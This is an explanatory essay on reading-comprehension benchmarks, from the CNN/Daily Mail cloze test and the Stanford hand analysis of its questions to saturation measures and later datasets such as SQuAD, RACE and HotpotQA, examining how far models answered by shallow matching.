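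Both networks score how well the text at each mention of a name fits the question, and add up the scores over all the mentions. The classifier's two most valuable features, n-gram match and frequency, are a crude version of the same procedure. The networks' version is better because they learn how to measure fit, so different words can match, and because y(t) comes from a network that processes the whole article and may carry information from further away.

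Adding up mentions also favours frequent names, as Kadlec and colleagues noted, and their network's accuracy fell sharply when the right answer was one of the rarer names in the article. In one question it got wrong, the network chose an entity that occurred seven times, six of them with the word "film", over the right answer, which occurred three times, once with "film". The team thought the word had probably misled the network. Favouring frequent names helps on most CNN questions, since the right answer is usually one of them.

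Wang and colleagues interpret the procedure more generously, dividing y(t) into two parts: a pointer to an entity and a property that the text ascribes to it. In their account, the attention measures how far that property implies the one in the question. Their measurements support the pointer part well, but can't show whether the matching of properties resembles implication, because a network that only recognised similar wording could produce the same numbers.

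### How far the argument reaches

These systems are only relatively simple. The classifier was trained on 380,000 questions and uses a parser that learned grammar from annotated sentences. It also relies on the coreference program that produced the entity markers, without which counting mentions would work less well. The parser matters little to the argument, since the classifier still got 65.6% on the validation questions without the dependency feature, compared with 61.8% for the best 2015 network. The entity markers matter more, but every system on this test had them.

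The gap between the classifier and the Stanford network, 5.7 points on CNN and 8.3 on the Daily Mail, is harder to explain. The classifier's success shows that its features are enough to get about 68%. It doesn't show how the network answered the additional questions, or whether the network used the same features for the questions both got right. Chen and colleagues attributed most of the gap to paraphrase, which the network handled much better in the questions they examined by hand. Recognising that two differently worded sentences make the same claim is part of understanding language, and the older features were bad at it. But it requires a good deal less than combining distant facts, which is what Hermann and colleagues had described.

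*A Framework for Evaluation of Machine Reading Comprehension Gold Standards* (2020) later reported a similar result on other datasets. It used a logistic regression with only five word-overlap features to pick out the sentences that support an answer, and reached an F1 of 66% on the DROP dataset and 40% on MultiRC. The regression found some signal even in a dataset whose makers had added documents containing many of the question's words to mislead such methods. Neural networks did significantly better, which the paper took as evidence that they can do more than match text. It did not conclude that they comprehend the text, because the datasets were poorly suited to testing that. The paper suggested developing a scale from text matching to reading comprehension and placing each system on it.

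Scores on the CNN test soon became too close to rank the systems. In their August 2016 talk, Chen and colleagues listed five networks that other teams had published in June and July. All five scored between 73.3% and 74.4%, a spread that could be due to chance given the size of the test set. The teams might have been running out of answerable questions, or their networks might all have been failing at the same kind of reading. Someone would have to read the questions to find out which.

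## What a hundred questions needed, and how high a score could go

Chen and colleagues drew 100 questions at random from the CNN validation set and read each one with its article. They judged that a single sentence or a partial clue was enough to answer 73, that two needed several sentences, and that a person could not reliably answer the other 25. If the sample is typical, even a perfect reader would score near 80%, and the best networks of 2016 were a few points short of that.

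### Six kinds of question

The team sorted the questions into six categories and printed one example of each. In the examples below, X marks the blank.

Thirteen of the hundred questions were exact matches, in which the words nearest the blank also appear next to an entity marker in the article. One question begins "it's clear @entity0 is leaning toward X", and the article has "it's clear @entity0 is leaning toward @entity60".

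Paraphrase was the largest category, with 41 questions. In these, exactly one sentence in the article makes the question's claim in other words. One example is "X says he understands why @entity0 won't play at his tournament". In the article, @entity3 writes on his event's website that @entity0 called him to say he would not be playing, so the answer is @entity3.

Nineteen questions in the sample had only a partial clue, meaning that no sentence fully matched the question but some shared words or ideas still pointed to the answer. One question asks for the title of a book by @entity2 that became a TV movie. The printed extract does not mention a movie, but it says @entity2 professes that "his @entity11 is not a religious book", which is enough to identify the title.

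Only two questions needed information from more than one sentence. In one of them, @entity6 says that X is doing a "duet all by himself". In the article, @entity6 introduces @entity17 in one sentence and describes the duet in the next, using only "he", so the reader has to work out that "he" is @entity17.

Eight questions had critical coreference errors, in which the program that assigns the markers failed on the answer or on an important name in the question. One reads: rapper X "disgusted," cancels upcoming show for @entity280. In the article, the hip-hop star @entity246 is cancelling an upcoming show for @entity249. @entity280 and @entity249 stand for the same group, but the program treated them as two. Chen and colleagues basically counted this category as unanswerable.

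The remaining 17 were ambiguous or very hard, which meant the team thought people could not confidently find the right answer. One example is "pilot error and snow were reasons stated for X plane crash". The article names three entities aboard the aircraft and three more near the crash site, and the crash could be named after several of them.

Hermann and colleagues had already come across such questions. In the appendix to their 2015 paper, they say ambiguous questions are fairly common and give the example "car bomb detonated near police vehicle in X". The article mentions a district, a city, a province and a country. The Attentive Reader chose the province, but the expected answer was the city.

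The table gives the counts, together with the number of questions in each category that the two Stanford systems answered correctly.

| Category | Questions in the sample | Plausible share of all CNN questions | Classifier correct | Neural reader correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 13 | 8–21% | 13 | 13 |
| Paraphrase | 41 | 32–51% | 32 | 39 |
| Partial clue | 19 | 13–28% | 14 | 17 |
| Multiple sentences | 2 | 1–7% | 1 | 1 |
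| Coreference error | 8 | 4–15% | 4 | 3 |
| Ambiguous or very hard | 17 | 11–26% | 2 | 1 |
| All | 100 | | 66 | 74 |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, and they are wide because 100 questions are a small sample. The last two categories together make up 25% of the sample, but their share of the whole set could plausibly be from 18% to 34%.

The sample looks typical, at least in overall difficulty. The neural reader answered 74% of it correctly, compared with 72.5% of the whole validation set, or 73.8% with the markers renumbered. The classifier got 66% of the sample and 67.1% of the whole set.

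Both systems answered every exact-match question correctly. The neural reader got seven more paraphrase questions right than the classifier and three more partial-clue questions, but two fewer across the last two categories combined. This is the evidence for the claim that neural networks were better at recognising paraphrase. It rests on few questions, but an advantage on paraphrases is what one would expect, since the classifier cannot recognise that two different words mean the same thing. Each system got one of the two multi-sentence questions right, which is too little evidence to show whether either could combine sentences.

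### One sentence or several

Hermann and colleagues wrote in 2015 that most of the questions needed several sentences. Chen and colleagues found two such questions in a sample of 100, which they said was fewer than they had expected. Chance can't explain the difference. If half of all CNN questions needed several sentences, the probability of finding two or fewer in a random sample of 100 would be about 4 in 10²⁷.

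The category definitions could partly explain why Chen and colleagues found only two questions that needed several sentences. When a question fitted more than one category, they put it in the earliest one on their list. A question therefore counted as an exact match if the words around its blank matched words in the article, even if a careful reader would have wanted a second sentence to be sure. The two questions fitted none of the three easier categories, so the number that call for several sentences in some looser sense may be higher.

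The number of questions that needed several sentences is probably still too low to support the 2015 claim. Even if every partial clue, coreference error and ambiguous question needed several sentences, adding the two that the team did label that way would give only 46, less than half. The claim could hold only if some of the 54 exact matches and paraphrases also needed several sentences, and the team thought each of those could be answered from one place in the article.

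The coreference program had also linked names across sentences before anyone read the questions, so some questions that can be answered from one sentence in the anonymised version might require two in the original.

All of these labels are judgements, and the team itself called the classification rough. It did not report how often different people agreed on a label. The rapper question shows how much room there was for disagreement. Despite the broken marker, the article has a hip-hop star cancelling an upcoming show, and most readers would probably answer @entity246. By the published definitions the question could have gone under partial clue, which comes earlier on the list. (The team did publish the file name and category of all 100 questions, so anyone can check them.)

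Trischler, Wang and colleagues (2016) adapted these categories for their own dataset, *NewsQA*, but put doubtful questions in the harder category. The same question could count as a paraphrase under one paper's rule and as a multi-sentence question under the other's, so the two papers' percentages are not directly comparable.

### Working out the ceiling

The first four categories contain 75 questions that a good reader should be able to answer. The neural reader got 70 of them right, or 93%. Chen and colleagues therefore called its performance on the clear single-sentence questions near-optimal and saw little room for more sophisticated language understanding to improve results on this dataset.

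Their paper says that the 25 unreliable questions would be a barrier to any accuracy much above 75%, apart from lucky guesses. The neural reader's results allow a rough estimate of the luck. If A is the share of answerable questions and g is the share of the others that a system gets right anyway, then a system that makes no mistakes on the answerable questions scores

ceiling = A + g(1 − A)

The neural reader got 4 of the 25 unreliable questions right, so g is 0.16 and the ceiling is 0.75 + 0.16 × 0.25 = 0.79. The classifier got 6 right, which would give a ceiling of 0.81. These figures are consistent with another remark in the paper, that the prospects for getting "the final 20%" right looked poor.

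If g stays at 0.16 and A varies over its plausible range, from 66% to 82%, the ceiling varies from 71% to 85%. The true uncertainty is larger, because four questions out of 25 are too few to estimate g well.

Random guessing is right only about 4% of the time, so it should get less than one of the eight questions with coreference errors right. The classifier got four right and the neural reader three, so "luck" is also not quite the right word. Both systems presumably used cues that a broken marker leaves intact, such as the upcoming show in the rapper question.

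By contrast, one system got only two of the 17 ambiguous questions right, and the other got one. If most of these questions had had two equally plausible candidates, a system should have got eight or nine right. Either the questions had many plausible answers, or the systems tended to choose the wrong candidate.

A trained network might do better here than a person. From 380,000 training questions it could learn the habits of CNN's editors, such as whether "in X" at the end of a bullet point usually refers to a city or a country. That would raise g, and therefore the ceiling, without the network understanding any article better.

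### The scores that followed

Kadlec and colleagues, whose ensemble had reached 75.4% on CNN, took the Stanford analysis to mean that they might be very near the maximum. Other teams went a little further. These are the test accuracies of the best single networks, in per cent:

| Network | CNN | Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford neural reader, markers renumbered | 73.6 | 76.6 |
| EpiReader | 74.0 | – |
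| Attention-over-Attention Reader | 74.4 | – |
| ReasoNet | 74.7 | 76.6 |
| BiDAF | 76.9 | 79.6 |
| Gated-Attention Reader | 77.9 | 80.9 |

Cui, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Attention-over-Attention Neural Networks for Reading Comprehension*, built on the Attention Sum Reader, which compares each position in the article with a single vector for the whole question. Their network compares every word of the article with every word of the question, so each question word has its own set of attention weights over the article. To combine these sets, the network also computes attention from the article to the question and counts each question word in proportion to the average attention it receives. It then adds up the attention on each name's mentions, as the Attention Sum Reader does.

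*Gated-Attention Readers for Text Comprehension* (Dhingra, Liu and colleagues, 2016) describes a network that goes through the article three times. Between passes, it makes a separate summary of the question for each word in the article and multiplies the word's vector by that summary, number by number. This can shrink parts of the vector that are irrelevant to the question towards zero before the next pass. An early version scored 73.8% on CNN. A later version, which computed the question summaries differently and started from word vectors trained on far more text, scored 77.9%.

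BiDAF is the most informative of the three about what the test requires. Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues designed it for questions about Wikipedia paragraphs and adapted it to the news data (*Bi-Directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension*, 2016). To speed up training on the long articles, they cut each article into 19-word windows, one around each mention of an entity. The recurrent layers, which carry information from word to word, restart in each window. The network then adds up the probabilities for all mentions of the same entity. Even with its recurrent layers limited to 19 words at a time, BiDAF beat every earlier single network. That fits the hand analysis well, since most of the answerable questions depended on one place in the article.

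The Gated-Attention Reader's one-point lead over BiDAF on CNN is too small to mean much, because on a test with 3,198 questions the gap between two such scores can easily vary by a point through chance. The reader's four variants also differed by up to a point, scoring from 76.9% to 77.9%. Dhingra and colleagues tested the reader against the best earlier result on each dataset. On CNN that was the Stanford ensemble's 77.6%, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.319). On the Daily Mail it was BiDAF's 79.6%, and the reader's 1.3-point lead was significant (p < 0.00001), partly because the test had 53,182 questions.

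A score of 77.9% rules out the lower part of the ceiling's range, which started at 71%. It is also higher than the 75% of questions that Chen and colleagues thought answerable. If their sample is typical, a network with that score must be getting some of the other 25% right. If it answered all 75 answerable questions in a sample of 100, it would still need about three of the other 25. If it answered only 70 of the 75, like the Stanford network, it would need about eight. Some of the improvement after mid-2016 may therefore have come from better guesses on defective questions. Dhingra and colleagues and Seo and colleagues did not break down their CNN results by category, so the share is unknown.

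### Where the human score came from

Trischler and colleagues wrote that the strongest networks on the CNN/Daily Mail test nearly matched human performance. They named three networks, whose best CNN scores, including ensembles, ranged from 74.0% to 76.1%, and cited Chen and colleagues in the same sentence. They had not themselves tested people on these questions.

Other papers from the same year used the same figure. Onishi, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Who did What*, cited the Stanford paper for an estimate of 75% human performance on CNN. They listed it next to 84% for their own dataset, which they had measured by giving two people 100 questions. Soricut and Ding (2016), in *Building Large Machine Reading-Comprehension Datasets using Paragraph Vectors*, gave 75% for both CNN and the Daily Mail, although the Stanford sample contained no Daily Mail questions. Cui and colleagues and Dhingra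 and colleagues were more careful, listing a human score of 81.6% for the children's book questions and none for the news data.

The 75% is the share of 100 questions that the Stanford researchers judged answerable. None of these papers reports testing people on the anonymised CNN questions. A reviewer of the 2015 paper had asked how well people would do, and the question was still open.

A real measurement could have been above or below 75%, since people make mistakes on answerable questions and sometimes guess right on unanswerable ones. If they got 90% of the answerable questions and 16% of the others right, they would score about 72%. With 95% and 40%, they would score about 81%. The second pair is plausible, because when Soricut and Ding tested people on their own dataset, which has five options per question, the people got 57% of the questions they rated as hard right, though there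 were only about ten of these.

So the claim that machines had nearly caught up with human readers was not based on any human scores. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that the networks correctly answered close to the share of questions that the Stanford team considered answerable, and that share has a margin of error of about eight points either way.

### When a benchmark is saturated

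Scores on a benchmark can stop rising for more than one reason, though researchers often call the benchmark saturated in any case. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines saturation more strictly. The differences between the best systems must be too small to distinguish from noise, and their scores must be close to the highest the benchmark allows. If only the first condition holds, the paper calls the benchmark stagnated. The best systems on a stagnated benchmark may share a weakness that a later invention will remove, and scores will then rise again.

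The definition doesn't include human performance. Akhtar and colleagues point out that human scores are often missing or inconsistently measured, as on CNN, and that a benchmark can still separate systems after they have all passed the human level.

To measure saturation they compare the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅. Each score is a fraction between 0 and 1 on a test with n questions. The first step is to estimate how much the gap between the two scores could vary by chance, which is its standard error:

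SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n^α]

The next step is to divide the gap by this error, and the last is to turn the result into an index between 0 and 1:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

If the top five scores are identical, R is 0 and S is 1. As the gap grows relative to the noise, S falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues call the index S very low below 0.01, low from 0.01 to 0.3, moderate from 0.3 to 0.7, high from 0.7 to 0.9, and very high from 0.9 up.

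In the textbook formula, the exponent α is 1, and the error depends on the actual number of questions. Akhtar and colleagues normally set α to 0.5, which replaces n with its square root. The benchmarks they studied range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and they did not want the largest to look unsaturated merely because of their size.

For CNN, the five best single-network scores in the table above are 77.9, 76.9, 74.7, 74.4 and 74.0, so the gap is 3.9 points. With 3,198 test questions, the calculation gives:

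| | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of questions used in the formula | 57 | 3,198 |
| Standard error of the gap, in points | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| R | 0.49 | 3.65 |
| Saturation index S | 0.79 | 0.000002 |
| Category | high | very low |

The same five scores make the benchmark highly saturated or hardly saturated at all, depending on one setting.

The default looks too strict for this test. It treats 3,198 questions as if they were 57, so a gap between two networks would have to reach about 16 points to count as real. The Attentive Reader of 2015 scored 63.0%, 14.9 points below the Gated-Attention Reader. By this standard, that gap would be too small to show that the field had made any progress on CNN.

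Setting α to 1 assumes that the questions are independent, which is somewhat too lenient. The 3,198 test questions come from only 1,093 articles, and a network that misreads one article may get several questions wrong. Using the number of articles instead of the number of questions gives an R of 2.1 and an index of 0.01, on the border between very low and low. Neither setting accounts for the variation between training runs of the same network, which can be a point or more. The best network was probably better than the fifth best, but the top two were too close to separate.

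When Akhtar and colleagues raised α from 0.5 to 1, only 18.3% of their benchmarks stayed in the same category. The order of the benchmarks, from most to least saturated, changed much less (a rank correlation of 0.92). The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for deciding whether a particular one is saturated.

It also barely tests the second condition, nearness to the ceiling. The true ceiling is usually unknown, so Akhtar and colleagues substitute the best score so far, which means the leading system is always at the ceiling. They acknowledge that this makes saturation and stagnation hard to tell apart in practice.

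The CNN scores are an example of how this can mislead. The five networks that Chen and colleagues listed in their August 2016 talk were within 1.1 points of each other, with the best at 74.4%. The default setting gives them a very high index of 0.98. But the best score later rose by another 3.5 points, so the apparent saturation in the summer of 2016 was at least partly stagnation. Judging how much room is left requires an estimate of the ceiling that doesn't come from the scores. For CNN, that estimate is the 79% from the hand analysis, though it is imprecise.

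### Sixty benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text benchmarks for language models. Of these, 29 rated high or very high, including 14 in the top category. They also recorded properties of each benchmark, such as its age, its size and whether its test questions were public, to see which were associated with saturation.

Age and the number of test questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation in a regression that included all the properties. Age was a weak predictor on its own. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with more citations were also more saturated, but not significantly so after the team controlled for age.

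Among the 60 benchmarks, larger tests had lower saturation, and Akhtar and colleagues recommend more test questions as one way to keep a benchmark useful. The advice is sound, because more questions can reveal smaller differences. However, the link between test size and saturation is partly built into the formula. If the five CNN scores had come from a test as large as the Daily Mail's, with 53,182 questions, the index at the default setting would drop from 0.79 to 0.38, with no change in the networks or their scores.

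Keeping the test questions private made no measurable difference to saturation, even though it stops developers from tuning a system to the questions and keeps them out of the training data. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could have missed anything short of a very large effect. Its conclusion that private tests don't prevent saturation is stronger than the data allow. Benchmarks with open-ended answers were no less saturated than those with fixed options, and those groups were of similar size (31 and 28). Benchmarks written by experts seemed to take longer to saturate than others of the same age.

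Akhtar and colleagues do not regard saturation as bad in itself. If a benchmark really measures an ability, scores near the ceiling can mean that systems have mastered it. On CNN, mastery would only mean that a system can find the relevant place in a news article and recognise the question's claim there, often worded differently.

The study also advises designers to decide in advance when to revise or retire a benchmark. Hermann and colleagues had set no such point, and expected their data to remain a challenge for future research. In December 2016, a year and a half after the data's release, Soricut and Ding compared the best CNN score they knew of, 76.1%, with the supposed human level of 75%. They concluded that the dataset had "fulfilled its mission" as a reading test and was headed for retirement.

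## The datasets that replaced it and whether they needed reasoning

Researchers released three large alternatives to the CNN/Daily Mail test in 2016 and three more by 2018. The papers introducing the first five cited the Stanford analysis, and Christopher Manning, who had co-written it, helped build the sixth. Each team made a different design choice to stop shallow matching. Other researchers later examined two of the datasets closely, SQuAD and HotpotQA, and found that a system could do well on both while combining very little information.

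### A question from one article, a passage from another

CNN questions were easy to match partly because a bullet point and its article describe the same events in similar words. Onishi and colleagues used two articles for each question in their dataset, Who-did-What. They made the question by deleting a person's name from the first sentence of a newswire article. For the passage, they used a search engine to find a second article that mentioned the same person and had appeared within two weeks of the first. They rejected passages with a sentence too similar to the question.

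The deletion also removed any description attached to the name, so the whole phrase "Apple founder Steve Jobs" became a blank. In the Clarkson item, this rule would have removed "producer", the word that gave away the answer.

The passages keep people's real names, and the system chooses among two to five people named in the passage. To make the questions harder, the team removed those that four simple methods could answer. One method picks the first person mentioned, another picks the person mentioned most often, and the other two use word statistics to guess which name is likely. Before filtering, picking the person mentioned most often gave the right answer 61% of the time, compared with 32% for random guessing.

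The team grouped the questions by which of the four methods answered them correctly, then calculated what share of each group to keep so that no method did much better than guessing. For example, the most-frequent-person rule gets 610 of every 1,000 questions right and 390 wrong. For its accuracy to fall to 32%, the 390 it gets wrong must make up 68% of the remaining questions, which leaves about 574 and removes 426. Suppressing all four methods removed 49.9% of the questions, not much more than the 43% needed for this one, so the methods must often have been right about the same questions.

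Networks scored lower on the filtered dataset than on CNN, even though guessing is right much more often with so few options. The Attention Sum Reader fell from 70% to 57% and the Stanford reader from 73% to 64%. Onishi and colleagues thought the Attention Sum Reader had lost more because it relied on how often a name occurs. That is plausible, but they had replaced the names with markers only for the Stanford reader and the older Attentive Reader, so the two drops weren't measured under the same conditions. A rule that only counts overlapping words still got 47%, 15 points more than guessing. The filter had targeted frequency, position and likely names, and word matching could still answer some of the questions that remained.

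### Questions written by people

Rajpurkar and colleagues objected that a passage only suggests the answer to a cloze question. They wanted questions whose answers follow from the text. For SQuAD, they paid crowdworkers to write up to five questions about each Wikipedia paragraph, asked them to use their own words, and disabled copying and pasting.

The answer can be any span, or unbroken run of words, in the paragraph, and the system gets no list of options. A paragraph of 155 words, about the average, contains 155 × 156 / 2 = 12,090 spans, compared with about 26 entities in a CNN article. But the workers could see the paragraph as they wrote the questions. Of the 192 questions the team labelled, only 13.6% required several sentences to answer.

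Trischler and colleagues built NewsQA from the CNN articles and bullet points of the 2015 test. One group of workers saw only an article's headline and bullet points, and asked what they wanted to know. Another group read the article and marked the answer, or reported that there wasn't one. The first group couldn't copy the article's sentences because they hadn't seen it, and the team also rejected questions that repeated too much of the bullet points.

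The NewsQA team then tested whether hiding the article had reduced word overlap. They used a simple rule that adds up the weights of the words each sentence shares with the question, counting rarer words more, and picks the sentence with the highest total. That sentence contained the answer 79.4% of the time on SQuAD and 35.4% of the time on NewsQA. Because NewsQA articles are longer, the team also joined SQuAD paragraphs into passages of similar or greater length. The rule did worse on these but still scored well above its NewsQA result. This is good evidence that hiding the article reduced word overlap, but it doesn't show that the questions need reasoning, since a question that only uses synonyms would also defeat the rule.

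### Examinations, books and pairs of documents

Lai, Xie and colleagues (2017) built *RACE* from multiple-choice questions in English exams for Chinese students aged 12 to 18. They expected the questions to need reasoning because teachers had written them to test comprehension and the options don't have to use the passage's words. Some questions ask for the best title or the writer's attitude.

One passage shows how a good examiner can write a wrong option that misleads a word matcher. A girl hands a letter back to the mailman and says she can't afford the postage. She later explains that marks on the envelope had already told her what she wanted to know. A question asks why she returned the letter, and one of the wrong options, that she had no money to pay, appears almost word for word in the text.

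Lai and colleagues had crowdworkers label 500 questions, and compared the results with earlier counts for other datasets:

| What the question needs (% of sample) | CNN | SQuAD | NewsQA | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching words | 13.0 | 39.8 | 32.7 | 15.8 |
| Recognising a paraphrase | 41.0 | 34.3 | 27.0 | 19.2 |
| Inference from partial information or one sentence | 19.0 | 8.6 | 13.2 | 33.4 |
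| Combining several sentences | 2.0 | 11.9 | 20.7 | 25.8 |
| Ambiguous or unanswerable | 25.0 | 5.4 | 6.4 | 5.8 |

Three groups made these judgements under different rules, so small differences mean little. By this count, though, SQuAD had three times as many plain word-matching questions as CNN/Daily Mail, the dataset it was meant to improve on. Its clearest improvement was that it had far fewer defective questions.

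The next attempt, *The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge* (Kočiský, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017), came from DeepMind. Its team included four of the seven researchers behind the CNN/Daily Mail test. The paper calls a bias towards prominent answers a serious limitation of the CNN/Daily Mail data, because a news story usually has few important entities and concerns one event. It also cites the Stanford analysis's finding that most of the questions can be answered from a single sentence, which contradicts the 2015 paper.

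Kočiský and colleagues suspected that the problem was writing questions from the same document that the system reads, as SQuAD also did. In NarrativeQA, the question writers saw only a plot summary from Wikipedia, while the system has to answer from the whole book or film script, which averages about 60,000 words. The writers also gave the answers in their own words. One question about *Ghostbusters II* asks how Oscar is related to Dana. The summary says that Dana has had a son, Oscar. In the script, a man makes faces at a baby in a buggy and compliments Dana on her good-looking kid, and the reader has to infer that Oscar is her son.

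*HotpotQA* was the most direct attempt to require more than one piece of text. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) showed crowdworkers the opening paragraphs of two Wikipedia articles and asked them to write a question that needed both. Most are bridge questions, in which one paragraph identifies something and the other gives the requested fact about it. A reader asked when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born first has to find out that he is Thom Yorke. The rest are comparisons, such as whether Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant played for more NBA teams. Researchers call combining documents in this way multi-hop reasoning, with one hop for each document.

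In the standard version, the system gets the two paragraphs that the worker saw and eight distractors, which a search program retrieved because they share words with the question. In a harder version, it has to search the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles. The designers also sampled questions from the most productive workers, and if nearly all of a worker's questions needed only one paragraph, they moved that worker's questions into the training data. Of the remaining questions, they used for testing only those that their own network could not answer with confidence. In a sample of 100 test and development questions, they judged that about 6% still needed only one paragraph.

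### The first scores

These are the figures that the designers published, with the best of their first neural or statistical systems in the last column:

| Dataset | Questions | Human score | First system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who-did-What | about 206,000 | 84% | 65% |
| SQuAD | 107,785 | 86.8 F1 | 51.0 F1 |
| NewsQA | 119,633 | 69.4 F1 | 50.0 F1 |
| RACE | 97,687 | 73.3% | 44.1% |
| NarrativeQA, from summaries | 46,765 | 57.0 ROUGE-L | 36.3 ROUGE-L |
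| NarrativeQA, from full stories | the same | not measured | 14.0 ROUGE-L |
| HotpotQA, ten paragraphs | 112,779 | 91.4 F1 | 59.0 F1 |
| HotpotQA, all of Wikipedia | the same | not measured | 34.4 F1 |

The rows can't be compared with each other. F1 and ROUGE-L both give partial credit for words shared with a reference answer, so people lose points for harmless differences in wording. If the reference is "1996" and someone answers "in 1996", half the answer's words are right and it covers the whole reference, which gives an F1 of 67.

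The designers took the gaps between people and machines as a sign that their datasets demanded something the machines lacked. In some cases it's doubtful that this was reasoning. On RACE, where guessing gives 25%, the Stanford reader did no better on word-matching questions than on those that needed inference. Lai and colleagues found this surprising, and suggested that similar options such as "green" and "red" may be hard for a network to tell apart. Whatever the cause, a network that fails the easy questions as often as the hard ones isn't failing because of the reasoning. (The paper also gives a human ceiling of 94.5%, but this is the share of questions that the team judged valid, much like the 75% that others had called human performance on CNN.)

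The low NarrativeQA scores have a similar problem. The networks could not process a whole book, so a search program used the question as a query to pick out 200-word chunks. With those chunks, the best network scored 14.0, barely above the 13.2 of a network that saw only the question. Most of the difficulty seems to have been in finding the right passage. Nobody measured how well people did with the full stories either; the human score comes from people who had the summaries.

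### Dates near the right words

SQuAD's first system scored 36 points below humans, and by the end of 2016 neural networks had closed most of that gap. Many of them had elaborate layers for comparing each word of the question with each word of the paragraph. Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017), in *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, asked whether those layers were necessary.

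They started from a rule of thumb, which is to look for a span of the right type with many of the question's words nearby. One SQuAD question asks when building activity occurred on St. Kazimierz Church. The paragraph mentions building activity in many palaces and churches, and later gives a list: Krasinski Palace (1677–1683), Wilanow Palace (1677–1696) and St. Kazimierz Church (1688–1692). A careful reader connects the two sentences. Following the rule of thumb means looking for a date, because the question asks "when", and picking the one of the three candidates that is beside "St. Kazimierz Church".

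Their first system follows this rule closely. For a span that starts at word s and ends at word e, it computes

g(s,e) = type score(s,e) + context score(s,e)

The type score compares the span and the words around it with the question word, or with a phrase such as "year" in "what year". The context score depends on how many of the question's words, or similar ones, occur within 5, 10 and 20 words on either side. The system averages word vectors and mostly ignores word order. It still reached an F1 of 56.2 on the development questions, five points more than the logistic regression, which used 180 million features.

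The second system, FastQA, adds a recurrent network that processes the words in order, but leaves out the elaborate comparison layer. Its main advantage was information about which words in the paragraph also occur in the question. A plain version without this information scored 58.2. Marking each word of the paragraph as present in or absent from the question raised the score to 71.8. The finished FastQA scored 77.1 on the test questions, compared with 77.9 for the best single system on the public results list at the time.

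Weissenborn and colleagues then examined 50 questions that FastQA had answered correctly, and judged that the rule of thumb covered about 44. That doesn't prove that FastQA followed the rule, because a system that understood the paragraph would give the same answers. The errors are better evidence, since the researchers attributed about 35 of 55 directly to the rule. For example, one question asks for the date of the record low temperature in Fresno, and the paragraph gives the dates of both the record high and the record low. FastQA chose the date of the high, which fits the rule because it is a date and appears near "temperature" and "Fresno".

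### One sentence at a time

In *Efficient and Robust Question Answering from Minimal Context over Documents*, Min, Zhong and colleagues (2018) checked by hand how much of a paragraph is needed to answer a SQuAD question. Of 50 questions, 45 needed one sentence, three needed two, one needed three or more, and one had no answer in the paragraph. So 92% of the answerable questions needed only one sentence. The sample is small, but two larger counts, by the designers of SQuAD and of NewsQA, also found that only 12 to 14% of questions need several sentences.

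The team also trained a network on only the sentence that contains the answer. It scored 85.1, compared with 83.1 for the same network with the full paragraph. A rise isn't surprising, since selecting the sentence in advance does the searching and removes most of the wrong candidates. More importantly, the one-sentence network correctly answered 93% of the questions that the full-paragraph network got right, so very few of the full-paragraph network's correct answers depended on anything outside that sentence.

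NewsQA looked less demanding in this test than in its designers' test. The one-sentence network answered 86% of the questions that the full-article network got right. Min and colleagues also trained a selector that scores each sentence without information from the others. It found the right NewsQA sentence 71% of the time, compared with 35% for the designers' version of word overlap and 50% for a version that Min's team tried. Hiding the article from the question writers had made their wording differ from the article's, but a network could learn to handle much of that difference.

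### A two-step question with a one-step answer

HotpotQA should have avoided this problem, because its questions are about facts in two different paragraphs. Sewon Min, who had led the SQuAD study, tested it with another team in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019). The paper prints one question with all ten of its paragraphs. The question asks what people used to call an animal, and identifies the animal only as the one whose habitat a nature reserve, the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala, exists to protect.

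The reader is meant to learn from paragraph 5 that the Lomako Forest Reserve was set up to protect the habitat of bonobo apes, then find in paragraph 1 that the bonobo was "formerly called the pygmy chimpanzee". A reader who has only paragraph 1 cannot know that the reserve protects bonobos.

But the reader doesn't need to know that. The question asks for an animal's former name, and paragraph 1 is the only one of the ten that describes an animal. Eight of the others are about nature reserves, islands and a French commune. One of these mentions tortoises and another mentions goats, but neither gives a former name for them. A system can skip the reserve, look for an animal that used to be called something else, and answer "pygmy chimpanzee".

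The distractors are weak because the search program chose paragraphs that share words with the question. The most distinctive words in this question are "Réserve Naturelle", and all eight distractors contain that phrase. They make it harder to find the right reserve, which is the first step, but no harder to find the right animal, which is the second. For the second step to be hard, the set would need to include other animals whose names have changed.

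To find out how common this is, Min and colleagues built a system that cannot connect paragraphs because it processes the question with only one paragraph at a time. The system uses BERT, a language model that Google had trained on a large body of text and that other researchers could adapt to their own tasks. For each of the ten paragraphs, it produces an answer and a score for how likely the paragraph is to contain no answer. It then gives the answer from the paragraph with the lowest score.

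This system reached an F1 of 67.1 on the validation questions. In March 2019, the best entry on HotpotQA's results list had 69.8 on the test questions, and the designers' own network had 59.0. Part of the lead over the designers' network must come from BERT, which was much stronger than earlier language models. But a stronger model that works on one paragraph at a time still can't combine two, so using BERT doesn't weaken the argument.

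People could also do without the second paragraph. The team gave graduate students 200 bridge questions with the paragraph containing the answer and the eight distractors, but without the other relevant paragraph. The students scored 82.1, while another group with all ten paragraphs scored 87.4.

The team sorted 100 bridge questions by hand. Only 27 needed both paragraphs. Another 35 had a shortcut because the distractors were weak, as in the bonobo question. In 26, part of the question was redundant. One of these was about which industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures. The company had only one founder, so the description of him isn't needed to answer the question. Eight were plain one-step questions, and four had wrong or ambiguous answers.

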